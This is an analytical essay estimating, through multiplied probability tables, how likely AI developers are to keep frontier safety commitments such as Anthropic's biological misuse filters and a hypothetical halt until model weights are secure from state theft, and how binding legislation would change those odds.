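In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined how much twelve companies commit to in their safety frameworks. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published the relevant quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores. Their ideal framework pairs a measurable level of danger with a measurable level of protection, and requires the company to stop development or deployment if it cannot provide that protection.

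No framework came close to this ideal. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. If a company never defines "acceptable" risk, it is hard to tell whether it has broken a promise to keep risk acceptable.

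The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their rules. But a company that copied the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent, so the companies could have avoided much of the shortfall. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally doesn't state how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

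Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written, so a score of 34 per cent does not mean a 34 per cent chance that a promise will take effect. A company can do more or less than its documents require. OpenAI, for example, had working biological filters in July 2025 under a framework that critics considered vague.

The scores are also out of date. Two months into 2026, the highest scorer dropped its general pledge to pause, which would probably lower its score on halting development. It has since added Risk Reports and outside reviews, which should raise its score on governance. OpenAI has added levels for loss of control, where the study found safeguards badly underdeveloped, although it calls most of those levels exploratory. California and the European Union can now enforce some of these promises, and outside evaluators work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. These changes help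 outsiders learn that a company has crossed a threshold, but they have done less to make the company stop.

### Keeping the biological filters

A promise that is easy to keep, and that a company already keeps, should have a good chance of taking effect. Anthropic promises to run filters on its models that are at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, whatever its competitors do. Suppose that in 2027 it releases a new frontier model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. The commitment takes effect if filters of that strength are running when customers first use the model.

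The table gives a low and a high estimate of the chance that each of the four links holds, assuming the earlier ones have held. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the figures are judgements informed by the facts beside them.

| Link | Low | High | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 0.95 | 0.99 | Anthropic has applied this safeguard since May 2025 without waiting for proof of danger |
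| Ready | 0.85 | 0.97 | The filters exist, and an automated system now searches them for jailbreaks, but Anthropic paused general releases in November until its filters improved |
| Willing | 0.95 | 0.99 | Anthropic met the ASL-3 standard at what it called reasonable cost |
| Rule intact | 0.92 | 0.99 | The promise survived the February 2026 rewrite, although Anthropic has amended its policy eight times |

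Multiplying each column gives the range:

0.95 × 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.71

0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.94

The midpoints give a probability of about 0.82, so this promise will probably take effect. It is most likely to fail on readiness. Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks is good evidence that the company can find faults, but it still has to fix them before release. The pause in November supports both the low and the high end of the range, because Anthropic thought its existing filters were inadequate for new frontier models and held the models back.

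The commitment could take effect and still give less protection than it did in 2025. It sets a minimum strength for the filters, but attackers can use better AI models to look for weaknesses. Anthropic says it expects to keep individuals and small teams from becoming significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with its models, but it cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. An estimate of the probability that the filters would stop those attackers would have to be lower than 0.82.

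### Halting until states cannot steal the weights

No developer in the table promises to halt until it can protect its model weights from state-backed thieves. If Anthropic had promised to stop training more capable models when it crossed the AI-research threshold, and not to resume until it had that protection, the response would be the halt itself. Anthropic would then be ready if it could stop the work and survive the interruption, even if the security wasn't yet in place. The figures in this table are judgements too.

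| Link | Low | High | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 0.40 | 0.80 | Anthropic declared this threshold met in November, but Karnofsky had felt enormous pressure to find higher thresholds uncrossed when a crossing could force a halt |
| Ready | 0.60 | 0.90 | OpenAI stopped some of its training at short notice, and Anthropic raised $81 billion, but neither has tried a long halt |
| Willing | 0.05 | 0.25 | The delays so far have been measured in weeks, while this one could last for years |
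| Rule intact | 0.50 | 0.90 | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than nine months before it declared the threshold met |

The result is much lower:

0.40 × 0.60 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.006

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.16

The midpoints give about 0.05, or one chance in twenty. The range for an intact rule is relatively high, even though Anthropic has already repealed this pledge, because this factor applies to a company that has recognised that the threshold has been met and is willing to stop. Such a company would have less reason to change the rule.

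Recent delays support a higher figure for willingness. In August OpenAI reported that securing its research systems had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research". After restarting the large training run it had held back for Astra, it still held back some smaller experimental runs. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. These are the companies' own accounts, but both did stop some training.

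None of these delays resembles an open-ended halt. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, 27 days after the company first said it couldn't rule out that the model was Critical. Anthropic's planned delay is at least six weeks. If the necessary security took two years to build, the halt would last about seventeen times as long as that six-week minimum. Amodei's opposition to a general pause also makes it hard to put the probability of willingness to halt much above one in four.

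The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the postponement helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This suggests that a fixed pause can improve security even when it is far too short to keep out a foreign intelligence service, though the count alone doesn't show how serious the faults were or how many remain.

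### Which link matters most

In the next table, one link at a time changes from its low figure to its high one while the other three stay at their midpoints.

| Link that changes | Keeping the filters | Halting for security |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 80% to 83% | 3% to 6% |
| Ready | 76% to 87% | 4% to 6% |
| Willing | 80% to 83% | 2% to 8% |
| Rule intact | 79% to 85% | 3% to 6% |

Whether Anthropic keeps the filters depends most on readiness, so better engineering and testing would do the most to help it keep that promise. The chance of a halt depends most on willingness, and because the high estimate for willingness is 25 per cent, the chance of a halt cannot exceed that even if the other three links are certain.

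Even if a company were certain to be willing to halt, but the other links stayed at their midpoints, the halt would take effect only about 32 per cent of the time. The company might fail to recognise the crossing, be unable to sustain the halt, or have changed the promise beforehand.

### If rivals are bound too

Suppose a law required every leading developer to halt under the same condition. An outside body would judge whether one had crossed the threshold, and the penalties would be large enough to matter to a company worth more than a trillion dollars. These are again judgements.

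| Link | One company alone | Every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 0.40–0.80 | 0.60–0.85 |
| Ready | 0.60–0.90 | 0.70–0.95 |
| Willing | 0.05–0.25 | 0.40–0.80 |
| Rule intact | 0.50–0.90 | 0.70–0.95 |
| Chance of a halt | 0.6%–16% | 12%–61% |
| Chance at the midpoints | 5% | 30% |

Willingness accounts for most of the improvement. If only that link moved to its new range, the middle estimate would rise from 5 to 19 per cent. The other links improve less. An outside judge has no product to release, but would have to rely on the same imprecise measurements of acceleration. A company could sustain a halt more easily if its customers had no unrestricted rival to turn to. It also could not repeal a law by itself, although Germany and France showed that powerful members can get common rules loosened.

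The penalties are necessary because a developer would still lose a lot by halting for a long time, even if its rivals were bound to halt too. In the earlier example with invented figures, a developer whose rivals were likely to stop would still wait only about eight weeks, so a halt lasting years would need much stronger enforcement.

It also matters whether the law binds foreign developers. Anthropic's policy says that developers covered by a credible safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. An agreement that credibly bound Chinese developers could therefore lower the required level of security and shorten the halt. If the law covered only American companies, they would still have to defend against the same foreign attackers and could still argue that a halt would let China overtake them. Their willingness to halt would then probably be nearer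 the bottom of its range.

Nothing on this scale is in force. Amodei has proposed American legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and Lotz reports that he wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Amodei also notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged companies to accept embedded evaluators. Those evaluators would help with recognition, but a halt depends less on that link.

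Binding rivals would raise the middle estimate for the biological filters by less than two percentage points, even if it raised willingness from its midpoint to 0.99.

### How much confidence the figures deserve

Very few cases are available to check these estimates against. When developers could not rule out that a new model was dangerous in biology, they added protections on at least three well-documented occasions in 2025, at Anthropic in May, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in August. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for small samples, estimates the chance of another success as

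(successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

Three successes in three cases give an estimate of 0.80 (4/5). This is close to the middle estimate for the filters, but it would have been 0.60 if one of the three companies had failed.

Astra is the only clear test of a promise to halt development. OpenAI stopped some of the work and continued the rest. The rule gives 1/3 if we count that as a failure and 2/3 if we count it as a success. Both are far above the 5 per cent estimate for halting until the weights are secure, but OpenAI had promised something much easier. A single case with a disputed outcome can't show whether that estimate is too low.

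The links also depend on one another. Each figure is meant to allow for that, but nobody has observed a company declare a threshold crossed knowing it would then have to stop for years. The chance that such a company would stop might be far above 25 per cent, because a company reluctant to stop would have avoided the declaration.

This matters more for promises that usually fail. Suppose that one developer in ten has a 0.9 chance of success at each of four links, and the rest have a 0.3 chance. The average chance at each link is 0.36, and multiplying that average across the four links gives less than 2 per cent. But the true average chance of succeeding at all four is above 7 per cent, almost all of it from the developers with the higher chance. An industry-wide estimate could therefore be badly wrong about any particular company.

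Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, partly because it publishes the most. Its August Risk Report has more than 60 pages on misalignment alone, and its policy pages list its own missed deadlines and weak tests. Publishing its mistakes can make a company look less reliable than one that publishes nothing, but Anthropic had the highest score in the twelve-company study, so it is probably more careful than most. Its record supports an estimate of about 82 per cent for its own filters, and a lower one for a company such as xAI, which has given outsiders much less evidence of how it behaves when a threshold is near.
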